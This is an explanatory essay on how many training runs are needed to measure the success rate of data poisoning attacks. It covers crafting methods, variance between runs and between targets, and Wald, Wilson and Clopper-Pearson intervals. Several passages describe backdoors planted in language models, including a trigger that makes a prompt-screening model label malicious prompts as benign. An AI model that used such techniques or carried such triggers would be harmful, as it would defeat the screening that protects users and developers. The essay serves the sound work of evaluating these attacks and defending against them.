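# How many training runs it takes to measure the success of a data poisoning attack

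## What does a poisoning success rate measure?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker alters a small part of the training set, and a model trained on it may then misbehave in a way the attacker chose, such as mislabeling one particular photograph or writing gibberish after a certain phrase. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) points out that large training sets are vulnerable because developers scrape much of the data from the web and often cannot check it.

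Researchers summarise how well a data poisoning attack works with an attack success rate, usually a percentage. To measure it, they train models on the poisoned data, and two training runs on identical data can give different results. The success rate is therefore an estimate from a sample of training runs, and what it estimates depends on which parts of the experiment the researchers repeated and which they held fixed.

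### One experiment from start to finish

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) attacked image classifiers, many of them trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They first draw a target, the test image whose prediction the attacker wants to change, and a wrong label for it. In their first listed case, the target is a dog and the wrong label is "frog". The attacker may alter 1% of the training set (500 images) and, in a typical setting, may shift each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The 500 images are all frogs and keep their label, so a person checking the data would find frogs labelled as frogs.

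The next step is crafting, the computation that produces the poisoned images. Geiping and colleagues take one network trained on clean data and compute the direction its weights would have to move for it to classify the dog as a frog. Then they adjust the pixels of the 500 frog images until training on them would push the weights in nearly the same direction. They do this from eight random starting points, with 250 steps each, and keep the set of images that matches the direction best.

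Crafting is a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested inside another: the attacker chooses pixel changes to make the wrong label likely, but the label depends on the network's weights, and those weights come out of a second optimisation, the victim's training on the altered images. An exact solution would require differentiating through the whole of training, which is infeasible for deep networks, so attackers approximate. In symbols, with pixel changes $\Delta$, weights $\theta$, network $F$, loss $\mathcal{L}$, target $x^t$ and wrong label $y^{\text{adv}}$:

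$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)$$

Only a victim run can show whether the approximation was good enough. A victim run is one complete training of the attacked model on the poisoned set, here 40 passes through the data from random starting weights. Afterwards, the researchers give the network the untouched dog picture and check the label. The attack succeeds only if the label is "frog", so "cat" counts as a failure even though it is also wrong. Geiping and colleagues note that the prediction usually leaves the correct class before it reaches the attacker's, so counting any wrong label as a success would give a higher rate.

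The target, its wrong label and the poisoned images made for it together form one case.

### Kinds of attack, training and defence

The dog-and-frog experiment is an example of targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen input without affecting its other outputs. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker teaches the model to react to a trigger, such as a small patch on an image or a phrase in a prompt, and later adds that trigger to any input they want the model to get wrong. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to lower the model's overall accuracy, so its success is measured by the drop in accuracy. NIST, the US standards institute, lists the three as separate classes in its taxonomy of attacks and calls the indiscriminate kind "availability poisoning". The rest of this discussion covers targeted and backdoor poisoning.

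The success rate depends as much on how the model is trained as on the attacker's aim. Training from scratch starts from random weights, while fine-tuning continues from already trained weights on new data, sometimes with every layer frozen except the last. Poisoning a fine-tuned model is often easier because the attacker can know most of the final weights in advance. Geiping and colleagues tested the objectives of two attacks designed for fine-tuning, Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope, in their own from-scratch setup. On an 18-layer network, these succeeded in 1.25% and 3.75% of runs, compared with 90% for the group's own method.

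A defence is anything the developer does to lower the attack's success rate, such as filtering suspicious examples out of the training set or limiting how much any single example can influence the weights. Geiping and colleagues tried to limit this influence by adding noise to the training gradients (differentially private training). Adding enough noise to push the success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more than 20%. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. The attacker has to craft new poisons for every case, and the success rate is a different quantity from that of an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. In 2021 Schwarzschild and colleagues still called adaptive poisoning attacks relatively unexplored.

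### Where the chance comes in

Two victim runs on the same poisoned data differ in their random choices. The training program sets the initial weights at random, reshuffles the data on every pass so that the poisoned images land in different batches, and randomly flips and crops images as data augmentation. A seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, fixes all of these choices.

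Fixing the random seed does not make a training run fully repeatable. The low-level libraries that do arithmetic on graphics processors trade exact repeatability for speed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, point out that this behaviour cannot be seeded, only switched off, which made the library they tested about 15% slower. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that weights diverged within 100 steps when the graphics processor was the only source of randomness. Summers and Dinneen also found that changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent made the finished models vary about as much as if everything had been random. Fixing the initial weights while the data order varies, or the reverse, therefore does little to make outcomes repeatable.

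Chance also affects the result before training starts, through the choice of target and wrong label. Some targets are much easier to poison than others, and Schwarzschild and colleagues criticise earlier papers for testing only a fixed pair of classes, such as frog and airplane. The choice of images to poison matters too. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in one backdoor experiment, careful selection gave 92.3% success and random selection gave 87.1%, with the same number of poisoned images.

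The meaning of a result reported over "three seeds" depends on what the seed controlled. In Lelle (2026), *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, each run's seed set the choice of poisoned examples, the initial weights and the data order, so the spread across runs describes an attacker who assembles a new poisoned set each time. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), on backdoors in language models, keeps the poisoned data constant and changes only the seed of the training program. This isolates the variation from training, though with just two seeds. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends randomising as many sources of variation as possible, which is sound advice for judging an attack method in general, but measuring the effect of one particular poisoned dataset requires keeping that dataset fixed.

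Every poisoning success rate holds for particular training settings. Unlike chance variation, the effect of those settings does not average out over more seeds. *Localize-and-Detect* compares 36 pairs of poisoned models that differ in the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. All 16 successful attacks came from the higher learning rate.

### Three quantities under one name

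Suppose researchers prepare $n$ cases and train $m$ victims on each. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the attack works in run $j$ of case $i$, and 0 if it fails. Each case has its own underlying probability of success, $p_i$, which is the share of successes that an endless series of victim runs on that case would give. The usual attack success rate estimates the average of these probabilities over all the cases that the researchers might have drawn:

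$$\mu=\mathbb{E}_i[p_i],\qquad \hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}Y_{ij}\Big)$$

The inner average is over the victims within a case, and the outer average is over the cases. Geiping and colleagues used ten cases with eight victims each on CIFAR-10, so their 90% success rate means the attack succeeded in 72 of 80 runs.

Very different attacks can have the same $\mu$. An attack that always works on half of all targets and never on the others has a $\mu$ of 50%, and so does an attack that works half of the time on every target. An attacker who can test the first attack in private will know before releasing anything whether it will work. With the second, every release has a 50% chance of working, whatever the private tests showed.

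A reader may want to know at least three things. One is how reliable a single fixed poisoned dataset is. This is a single $p_i$, and estimating it requires repeated victim runs on the same case. Another is how well the method does on an average target. This is $\mu$, the natural figure for comparing attack methods, and it can be estimated without repeated runs per case. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per experiment, each with a newly drawn target and one retraining. Their design covers many targets, but it cannot distinguish between the two imaginary attacks above.

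The remaining question is how well the attack does on the hardest targets, which we can measure by averaging $p_i$ over those targets only. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, argue that evaluations should report this figure, since an average over random targets mixes easy ones with hard ones and security claims concern the worst case. The argument holds for a claim that an attack can hit any target. For a defender, though, the worst case is the easiest targets, so Xu and colleagues advise finding and protecting those first.

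If researchers identify hard targets by their low observed success rates, they will partly be selecting targets on which the attack failed by chance, and the group will look harder than it is. Xu and colleagues avoid this by ranking targets without running any attack. One of their measures is how often the model classifies a test image correctly while training on clean data, averaged over 100 initialisations and 40 passes through the data on CIFAR-10. Images classified correctly almost throughout training tend to resist poisoning.

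### Test images and training runs

A victim run of a targeted attack ends in a yes or no, because its one target either receives the attacker's label or doesn't. A backdoor run yields a percentage, because researchers can add the trigger to as many test inputs as they like and count how many the model gets wrong. Lelle, who planted backdoors in a language model that screens prompts for malicious instructions, used 60 triggered prompts per model. *Localize-and-Detect* converts the percentage to a yes or no by calling an attack successful at 60% or above. This makes results easy to count but treats a success rate of 59% the same as zero.

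The percentage gives far more evidence than a yes or no about the model that was tested, but much less about the next model. Thousands of triggered test images from one model still count as one training run, because they all passed through the same weights, which came from a single random initialisation and data order.

How much this matters depends on whether errors within a run are correlated. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) trained the same CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times. One test image was classified correctly in only 36.2% of the runs, yet overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.15 percentage points, because errors on different images were nearly independent and cancelled in the average. One run can therefore be quite informative about ordinary accuracy, but it may give little information about how often an attack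 on a single target succeeds.

Success on triggered inputs probably varies more between runs than accuracy on ordinary test data, because success on every triggered input depends on how firmly the run has tied the trigger to the attacker's output. Jordan also found that accuracy is no longer nearly constant across runs when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. Lelle's results with 20 poisoned examples also suggest this. Success averaged 72.8% across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 17.1 points. If the 60 prompts were independent, each with that same chance of success in every run, the standard deviation would be about 6 points. With 19 poisoned examples, however, it was only 5.5 points, and three runs are too few to measure a spread well.

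The number of training runs is therefore the first number to look for. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, three seeds for each of 24 configurations, and tested the trigger on 300 prompts. However many prompts they used, only three runs show how much results vary between training runs of any one configuration. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which studies poisoning that survives data filtering, rightly counts training runs as its evidence. It has 96, one for each combination of student model, attack subject and defence condition. Repeating every combination five times would have cost too much, so the variance it reports mixes differences between combinations with differences between runs, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

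### Standard error and confidence interval

The standard error expresses how far a reported average would typically fall from its true value if the researchers repeated the whole experiment with fresh random draws. Geiping and colleagues report 90% with a standard error of 3.87 points. They calculated it from the ten case averages, so it describes how much the result would vary with new cases, each with new victims. A standard error from eight victims on a single case would describe only the variation between training runs on that one poisoned dataset.

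A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a rule that, over many repeated experiments, captures the true value 95% of the time. Any single interval either contains the true value or misses it, so the 95% describes the rule. With many independent cases, the interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. Not all papers use the term this way. Schwarzschild and colleagues give "confidence intervals" of one standard error to either side, which capture the true value only about 68% of the time.

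The standard error of a success rate depends on whether the unit is the image or the training run. Suppose a single backdoored model misclassifies 9,000 of 10,000 triggered images. Treating the images as independent gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which is a fair measure of the uncertainty about how that model would do on further triggered images. The standard error across training runs is unknown because the model was trained only once.

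## How much does success change between runs and between targets?

To see how much success varies between targets, Xu and colleagues ran 900 attacks with gradient matching, the method that Geiping and colleagues used in the dog-and-frog example. They took the first 100 airplane images in the CIFAR-10 test set and tried to make models misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes, poisoning 1% of the training set and running eight trials per attack. Overall, 78.94% of trials succeeded, but 58.67% of the attacks worked in all eight trials and 17.44% worked in three or fewer (less than 40%).

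Some of this spread would appear by chance even if all 900 attacks were equally strong. The right-hand column below gives the shares we would expect if every attack had a 78.94% chance of success in each trial.

| Successes in eight trials | Observed share of attacks | Expected share if all attacks were equally strong |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58.67% | 15.1% |
| 4 to 7 | 23.89% | 83.6% |
| 0 to 3 | 17.44% | 1.3% |

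The observed shares are far from the expected ones, so most of the variation comes from differences between cases (the intraclass correlation is high). Few individual attacks have a success rate near the 79% average. But eight trials can't prove that an attack always works. An attack that works 90% of the time would still succeed in all eight trials with 43% probability, so the top group probably includes a fair number of attacks that would sometimes fail.

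Xu and colleagues describe their eight trials as independent and used a different random set of starting weights for each, but they don't say whether they also crafted new poisoned images each time. If they crafted the images once per attack, the trials measure how reliable a single poisoned dataset is. If they crafted new images for each trial, the results also reflect luck in the crafting and measure how reliable the method is against a given target and label. Evidence from a different attack, discussed below, suggests that crafting adds little variation. If that holds here, the numbers would be similar either way.

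### Predicting which targets are hard

The measure that Xu and colleagues mainly use to rank targets without attacking them is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the share of the time that a network classifies an image correctly while it trains on clean data:

$$\mathrm{EPA}=\frac{1}{RE}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{e=1}^{E}c_{r,e}$$

Here $R$ is the number of random starting points and $E$ is the number of passes through the data. The term $c_{r,e}$ is 1 if the network from starting point $r$ labels the image correctly after pass $e$, and 0 otherwise. On CIFAR-10, each image's score averages 4,000 predictions. The idea is that an image whose predicted label keeps changing during ordinary training lies close to the boundary between two classes, so a small shift caused by poisoned data can put it on the other side.

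To test this, they picked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each of the ten classes. They attacked each image with all nine wrong labels and eight sets of starting weights, making 72,000 attacks in total. For airplanes, the success rate was 47.28% on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones. Individual images differed even more. One car with an EPA of 0.9988 was given the attacker's label in 22.22% of its runs, and another with an EPA of 0.0275 in 98.61%.

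In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label, a clean model already predicted the attacker's label, so the attack would count as a success even if the poison had no effect. Nearly all of these combinations probably involve low-EPA images, and they would make up about a quarter of the combinations for those images. Xu and colleagues excluded them when comparing wrong labels, but don't mention excluding them when calculating the 47.28% and 93.83% figures.

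Even so, two further experiments suggest that the gap is real. In the first, the attacker wanted airplanes labelled as birds, and the lower-EPA group included only images that the clean model classified correctly with more than 98% confidence. The attack succeeded in 90.5% of runs on these images and 46.8% of runs on the high-EPA images. The two groups had average EPAs of 0.925 and 0.996, so a small difference in training history went with a nearly twofold difference in success. The clean model's final confidence was slightly higher for the images that were easier to poison, so it did not help distinguish the two groups.

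The second experiment used a pretrained network and trained only its last layer. All 100 clean runs had classified every target image correctly at the end of training. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded on 94.7% of the low-EPA targets and 49.8% of the high-EPA ones.

EPA predicts success less well away from the extremes. Across 200 randomly drawn airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.144, so it accounted for about 2% of the variance. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511. The success rates may be part of the reason, because if many attacks succeed in all eight trials, as in the first experiment, no measure can rank those attacks against each other.

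The strength of the attack also affects how much the choice of target matters. Dogs are easy to poison. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded in 96.3% of runs for high-EPA dogs and 98.8% for low-EPA dogs. With only 0.1% poisoned, the rates were 26.3% and 66.2%. An evaluation that poisons a large share of the training set can therefore miss differences between targets that would appear with a smaller share.

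A larger budget didn't eliminate the difference in success between harder and easier images. In a separate test on ten harder (high-EPA) images, the success rate was 63.8% at a 1% budget, 77.5% at 2%, and 72.5% at 5%. On ten easier (low-EPA) images, it was 70.0% even at a 0.1% budget.

Success also depends on the intended wrong label. Across the 100 airplanes with extreme EPA scores, average success was 57% for the hardest wrong label and 74% for the easiest. The standard deviation between images was 42 percentage points for the hardest label and 35 for the easiest, so the choice of image mattered more than the choice of label.

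EPA failed to predict which targets were easiest to poison on TinyImageNet, a dataset of 200 classes with 500 training images each. For one wrong label, gradient matching succeeded in 65.6% of runs against the images with the highest EPA, 84.4% against those in the middle and only 25.0% against those with the lowest, which were supposed to be the easiest. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, saying that with so few images per class, the networks' predictions during training were too noisy to be informative. They also averaged EPA over eight starting points here instead of 100.

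The TinyImageNet comparison is a small experiment. All of its reported success rates are multiples of 1/32, which would fit four targets per group and eight runs per target. If that is right, the 41-point difference between the highest and lowest groups has a standard error of roughly 30 points, given how much the targets within each group differed. The result is a good reason to check EPA on a new dataset before trusting it, but weak evidence that the relationship reverses.

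These findings support scoring attacks on their hardest targets. Xu and colleagues recommend ranking the test images by EPA and reporting the success rate on the top k percent, but they don't specify k. For CIFAR-10 airplanes, the success rate would fall from about 79% on the first 100 images to about 47% on the 50 with the highest EPA, which would greatly weaken any claim that the attack can hit whichever image the attacker chooses.

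On TinyImageNet, the same procedure would have selected targets easier to poison than the ones at the bottom of the ranking. An evaluator would have to run at least some attacks across the range to confirm that the ranking works before calling the result a worst case. An evaluator can also use the ranking to help choose which targets to test.

### Repeated runs on one poisoned dataset

Earlier work had already found variation both between runs and between targets. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) developed an attack for victims that train from scratch, where the attacker knows neither the starting weights nor the order of the data. Poisons crafted on a single network fitted that network's weights and failed on others. The researchers therefore crafted poisons on 24 networks at different stages of training, and restarted each network from new random weights after a set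 amount of training.

To see the effect of the remaining randomness, they chose one bird image that the attacker wanted labelled as a dog and trained 72 victim networks at each of three poisoning levels: no poison, 0.5% of the training set and 5%. They tracked the adversarial loss, which is negative when the network gives the bird the attacker's label and positive when it doesn't. Without poison, the loss ended around 12 and the attack failed. At 5%, it settled around −6 and the attack nearly always succeeded. At 0.5%, it hovered around zero for most of training, so the attack worked on some networks and failed on others trained on identical poisoned data.

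Success varies most between runs when the attack works about half the time. For a yes-or-no outcome with success probability $p$, the variance between runs is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is one half and less than 0.05 when $p$ is 95%. Researchers who test only a very strong attack will see the same outcome in nearly every run and may conclude that the random seed hardly matters. A defence that weakens the attack can move $p$ closer to one half, where the seed matters most.

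Huang and colleagues also separated the randomness in crafting the poisons from the randomness in training the victim models. They crafted six sets of 500 poisoned dog images with different seeds, all aimed at the same bird image, and trained 300 victims on each set. Within each set, the adversarial loss spread widely around zero, and the attack succeeded on about half of the victims. The six distributions overlapped almost perfectly.

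For this target, the attack's success depended little on which of the six sets the attacker released, but a great deal on the random choices made by the victim's training program. With 300 victims per set, the standard error of each success rate is about three percentage points, so the experiment could have detected large differences between sets but not small ones. The experiment covers one target and one attack. Gradient matching may behave differently, although it crafts poisons from several starting points and keeps the best, which should also make them more consistent.

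Huang and colleagues also compared 20 airplane images that the attacker wanted labelled as frogs. The appendix text gives 20 victim runs per image, but the chart's caption gives 12, and the rest of the paper doesn't show which is correct. The success rates appear only in the chart. Huang and colleagues describe them as highly variable and conclude that the specific target image matters more than the pair of classes.

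If the true success rate were 50%, the standard error for one target would be 11 percentage points with 20 runs and 14 with 12. The disagreement about the number of runs therefore affects how confident we can be in a moderate gap between two airplanes, but a large gap would be clear with either number.

They also tested all 100 combinations of poison class and target class. Trucks were the hardest targets and frogs the easiest. Each combination had only five target images with two victims per image, so a class pair could look difficult just because it included one or two unusually hard images. To reduce computation, they trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 and used a large poisoning budget of 10%, which makes the absolute success rates hard to compare with those from the other experiments.

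Small differences between methods remain uncertain even with 100 runs. Huang and colleagues tested whether restarting the crafting networks helped by comparing poisons over 100 victim runs. The success rate was 60% with restarts and 51% without, which they call a modest but significant improvement. If each method had 100 runs, the nine-point difference has a standard error of about seven points, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

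### Why accuracy stays steady while a prediction flips

Overall accuracy usually changes very little between seeds, so these results may surprise anyone who has trained an image classifier several times. It changed little in the MetaPoison experiment too. Validation accuracy settled at about 80%, and the curves for the three poisoning levels were indistinguishable, even as the loss on the one target bird rose and fell.

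Jordan's finding that errors on different images are nearly independent explains how both can be true. Overall accuracy is an average over $N$ test images. Let $q_k$ be the probability that a freshly trained network classifies image $k$ correctly, and let $C_k$ be 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't. The variance of accuracy $A$ between runs is then:

$$\operatorname{Var}(A)=\frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_{k}q_k(1-q_k)+\sum_{k\neq l}\operatorname{Cov}(C_k,C_l)\right)$$

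The first sum adds up how unpredictable each image is on its own. The second measures how much errors on different images rise and fall together. When those errors are nearly independent, the second sum is small, and dividing by $N^2$ then shrinks the total.

Suppose that 900 of the 10,000 test images are coin flips and that every network treats the other 9,100 identically. If the coin flips are independent, the number of correct images has a standard deviation of 15, so accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, which is the value Jordan measured. Accuracy could therefore vary little between runs even if nearly a tenth of the test set were completely unpredictable. If the same 900 images all flipped together, the standard deviation would be 4.5 points.

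A targeted attack is measured on one image, so its result isn't averaged over many images. Even without poison, the image that Jordan found to be correct in 36.2% of runs would often change its label from one run to the next. Stable clean accuracy across seeds is therefore no evidence that an attack's success is stable. Clean accuracy also doesn't help a victim notice the attack, because the damage to one image is too small to show up in the average.

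### Starting weights and batch order

How much results vary between runs depends on the kind of model as well as the attack. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, worked mainly with support vector machines and logistic regression, two simple classifiers that are trained by solving a convex problem. In a convex problem, every local minimum is also a global one, and with the right form of regularisation there is only one, so training should reach the same model from any starting point. The researchers repeated each experiment four times, and in most cases all four runs misclassified exactly the same number of test examples.

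The results were different when Suya and colleagues moved to a small neural network with three layers. The task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and the attacker wanted the network to read 1s as 7s. Their baseline was a simple attack that adds mislabeled images. Repeated runs gave "wildly varying error rates" even when the share of poisoned data, starting weights and batch size were fixed. They attribute this partly to the order of the batches. Changing only the starting weights also made the results fluctuate strongly.

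Success here varied a lot between runs, even though it was averaged over many test images. The covariance term in the formula above is large in this case because the attack pushes a whole group of similar images towards the same wrong label, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. Adding more test images of the same kind won't reduce this variation. The same applies to backdoor attacks.

To compare their attack with the baseline, Suya and colleagues had to remove most of the randomness from training. They processed the whole dataset as one batch and gave the attacker the same starting weights that the victim would use. Their attack selects poisons one at a time and retrains the network after each choice. This process was unstable when each retraining used new starting weights. When the attacker knew the victim's starting weights, the attack beat the baseline by a wide margin, and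 the results were consistent across several seeds.

They then tested the more realistic case in which the attacker doesn't know the victim's starting weights, using ten seeds per experiment. The attack was less effective and its results varied widely between seeds, but it still outperformed the baseline. They attribute the variation to the starting weights, some of which already favour errors on the targeted digits, so those networks need fewer poisons.

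Giving the attacker the victim's seed in an evaluation can thus make an attack look stronger and more reliable than it would be in practice. However, this result comes from a small network and an easy task. On convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, the attack remained unstable even with all of these simplifications.

The arrangement of poisoned data within training can also affect success. In language model experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples per batch. When the poisoned examples were more concentrated, the model had to see more of them before the attack worked. They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data, and packing the same examples into fewer batches gives it fewer updates. They expect such dense batches to be rare in realistic attacks. Under ordinary random shuffling, the arrangement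 varies much less between seeds than it did in these experiments, so it explains at most part of the variation between runs.

### Repeated runs with language models

Large language models are far more expensive to train, so researchers repeat each experiment only a few times. Souly and colleagues used three seeds per configuration in their from-scratch experiments, where the backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the backdoor's effect by the rise in perplexity, a score that is high when text is hard to predict, and judged that a rise above 50 meant noticeable damage to the text.

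The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. With 500 documents, the ranges across the three runs overlapped between model sizes throughout training. The attack's success also tracked the number of poisoned documents seen more consistently in larger models.

The final results are so far above the threshold that three seeds reasonably support the claim that 250 documents are enough in this setup. Three seeds are much weaker evidence of how much results vary between runs, even when their results are close together. If runs are independent and no two give exactly the same value, a fourth run has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the first three. The experiment also provides little evidence about the region between 100 and 250 documents, where success presumably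 begins and where results would be most likely to differ between seeds.

The smaller experiments in the same study had different numbers of repetitions. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from three checkpoints to see whether the stage of training mattered. They used three seeds per checkpoint and reported 95% confidence intervals. With a low learning rate, the attack reached a high success rate after four poisoned batches from every checkpoint. With the original learning rates, results were noisier for the earliest checkpoint, which had the highest learning rate.

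For fine-tuning, the researchers ran five experiments per setting on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on GPT-3.5-turbo, plotted each run as a point and highlighted the median. Plotting each run lets a reader see outliers that a median alone would hide. They also examined how long backdoors survive further training on clean data. The backdoors faded at different speeds, but with only three combinations of poison density and frequency to compare, the researchers drew no conclusion about the cause.

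Lelle's backdoored prompt screener shows what a single seed can miss. The backdoor was in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train and attach to an existing language model, and the trigger was meant to make the model label malicious prompts as benign. The first sweep used one seed for each number of poisoned examples. The attack succeeded 1.7% of the time with 10 poisoned examples and 100% of the time with 25, and no numbers in between were tested.

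Those two numbers could come from a sharp threshold, where one or two more poisoned examples switch the backdoor on, or equally from a gradual rise with large differences between seeds. The first sweep couldn't distinguish these possibilities, so Lelle trained 30 more adapters, three for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24.

| Poisoned examples | Mean attack success | Standard deviation across three seeds (points) | Mean clean accuracy |
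|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 | 94.5% |
| 16 | 30.6% | 6.8 | 96.6% |
| 17 | 39.4% | 7.9 | 95.1% |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 | 95.7% |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 | 95.4% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 | 96.3% |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 | 95.1% |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 | 96.8% |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 | 95.7% |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 | 95.7% |

Success rises gradually across this range, and the apparent jump disappears. Results differ most between seeds at 20 to 22 poisons, where the attack usually works but isn't yet reliable. Clean accuracy stays within about two points throughout, as expected from Jordan's analysis.

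The dip at 22 poisons is probably noise. Mean success is 10 points lower than at 21, but the standard error of that difference is about 15 points. The standard deviations are also rough, since each is calculated from three runs. If results at a given number of poisons are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from about half to about six times the calculated one. The standard deviations also include variation from the choice of poisons, because each seed produced a new poisoned set.

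With 25 poisons, the success rate was 100% both for the single seed and across three seeds. This consistency depended on the trigger. With a longer trigger built from common English words, 25 poisons gave a mean success rate of 79.4% and a standard deviation of 9.7 points across three seeds.

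## How many runs does a confident success rate need?

An evaluation is easiest to analyse when it draws each case independently at random and trains one victim on it, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did. Each run then gives one independent success or failure. With this design, estimating a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 runs, and distinguishing two attacks whose rates differ by ten points takes several hundred. Ten runs can reveal only very large differences. Repeating a case usually adds less information about the average success rate than testing a new one, so designs that repeat cases need at least this many runs.

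If $x$ of $n$ runs succeed, the observed rate is $\hat p=x/n$. When the true rate is $p$, the standard error of $\hat p$ is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a measured success rate is largest when the true rate is 50%. It is then 29 percentage points for 3 runs, 16 for 10 runs and 5 for 100 runs.

### Why the textbook interval fails

Most introductory courses teach a 95% confidence interval of $\hat p\pm1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$, known as the Wald interval. It approximates the distribution of the number of successes with a smooth bell curve, and it estimates the standard error from the observed rate because the true rate is unknown.

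The standard error calculated from the observed rate is least reliable when that rate is near 0% or 100%. If every run succeeds, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. For example, Geiping and colleagues report a success rate of 100.00% with a standard error of 0.00 in one experiment without data augmentation. All ten cases had worked with all eight of their victims, but an eleventh case could still have failed.

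Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 95% and we test it ten times. There is a 60% chance that all ten runs succeed, in which case the 95% Wald confidence interval is 100% to 100% and misses the true rate. It also misses when six or fewer runs succeed. Overall, the interval contains the true rate only 40% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

The interval can also contain the true rate less than 95% of the time when that rate is 50%. With ten runs, it contains 50% only if the number of successes is between 3 and 7, which has a probability of 89%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated this probability, called coverage, for many combinations of true rate and sample size and found that more runs don't reliably raise it. At a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 runs, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. It jumps because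 the number of successes must be a whole number, so a small change in sample size can move a fairly likely count out of the range that gives a correct interval.

Textbooks often permit the Wald interval when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues point out that checking this rule requires knowing the true rate, and that meeting it doesn't guarantee good coverage. With 40 runs and a true rate of 50%, both expected numbers are 20, but coverage is only 91.9%.

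Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness in small tests of language models. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing the true accuracy at random between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results thousands of times, also contained it too rarely. When every run has succeeded, resampling can only produce more successes, so the bootstrap also gives a zero-width interval.

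### Intervals for small numbers of runs

The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but handles the standard error differently. We go through every possible true rate $p$ and keep those that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using the standard error that $p$ itself would produce:

$$|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

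$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

The interval's centre lies between the observed rate and 50%, and moves towards the observed rate as $n$ grows. The interval never extends below 0% or above 100%, and it has some width even when every run succeeds or every run fails.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. Its lower end $p_L$ is the true rate at which $x$ or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which $x$ or fewer would have that probability:

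$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom nk p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom nk p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025$$

The lower end is 0% if no run succeeds, and the upper end is 100% if every run does.

In the example with a true rate of 95% and ten runs, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 91% of the time and the Clopper-Pearson interval 99% of the time. The table below compares the three intervals for several results.

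| Successes | Wald (textbook) | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | −15.1% to 55.1% | 3.6% to 62.4% | 0.5% to 71.6% |
| 8 of 10 | 55.2% to 104.8% | 49.0% to 94.3% | 44.4% to 97.5% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72.2% to 100% | 69.2% to 100% |
| 45 of 100 | 35.2% to 54.8% | 35.6% to 54.8% | 35.0% to 55.3% |
| 55 of 100 | 45.2% to 64.8% | 45.2% to 64.4% | 44.7% to 65.0% |

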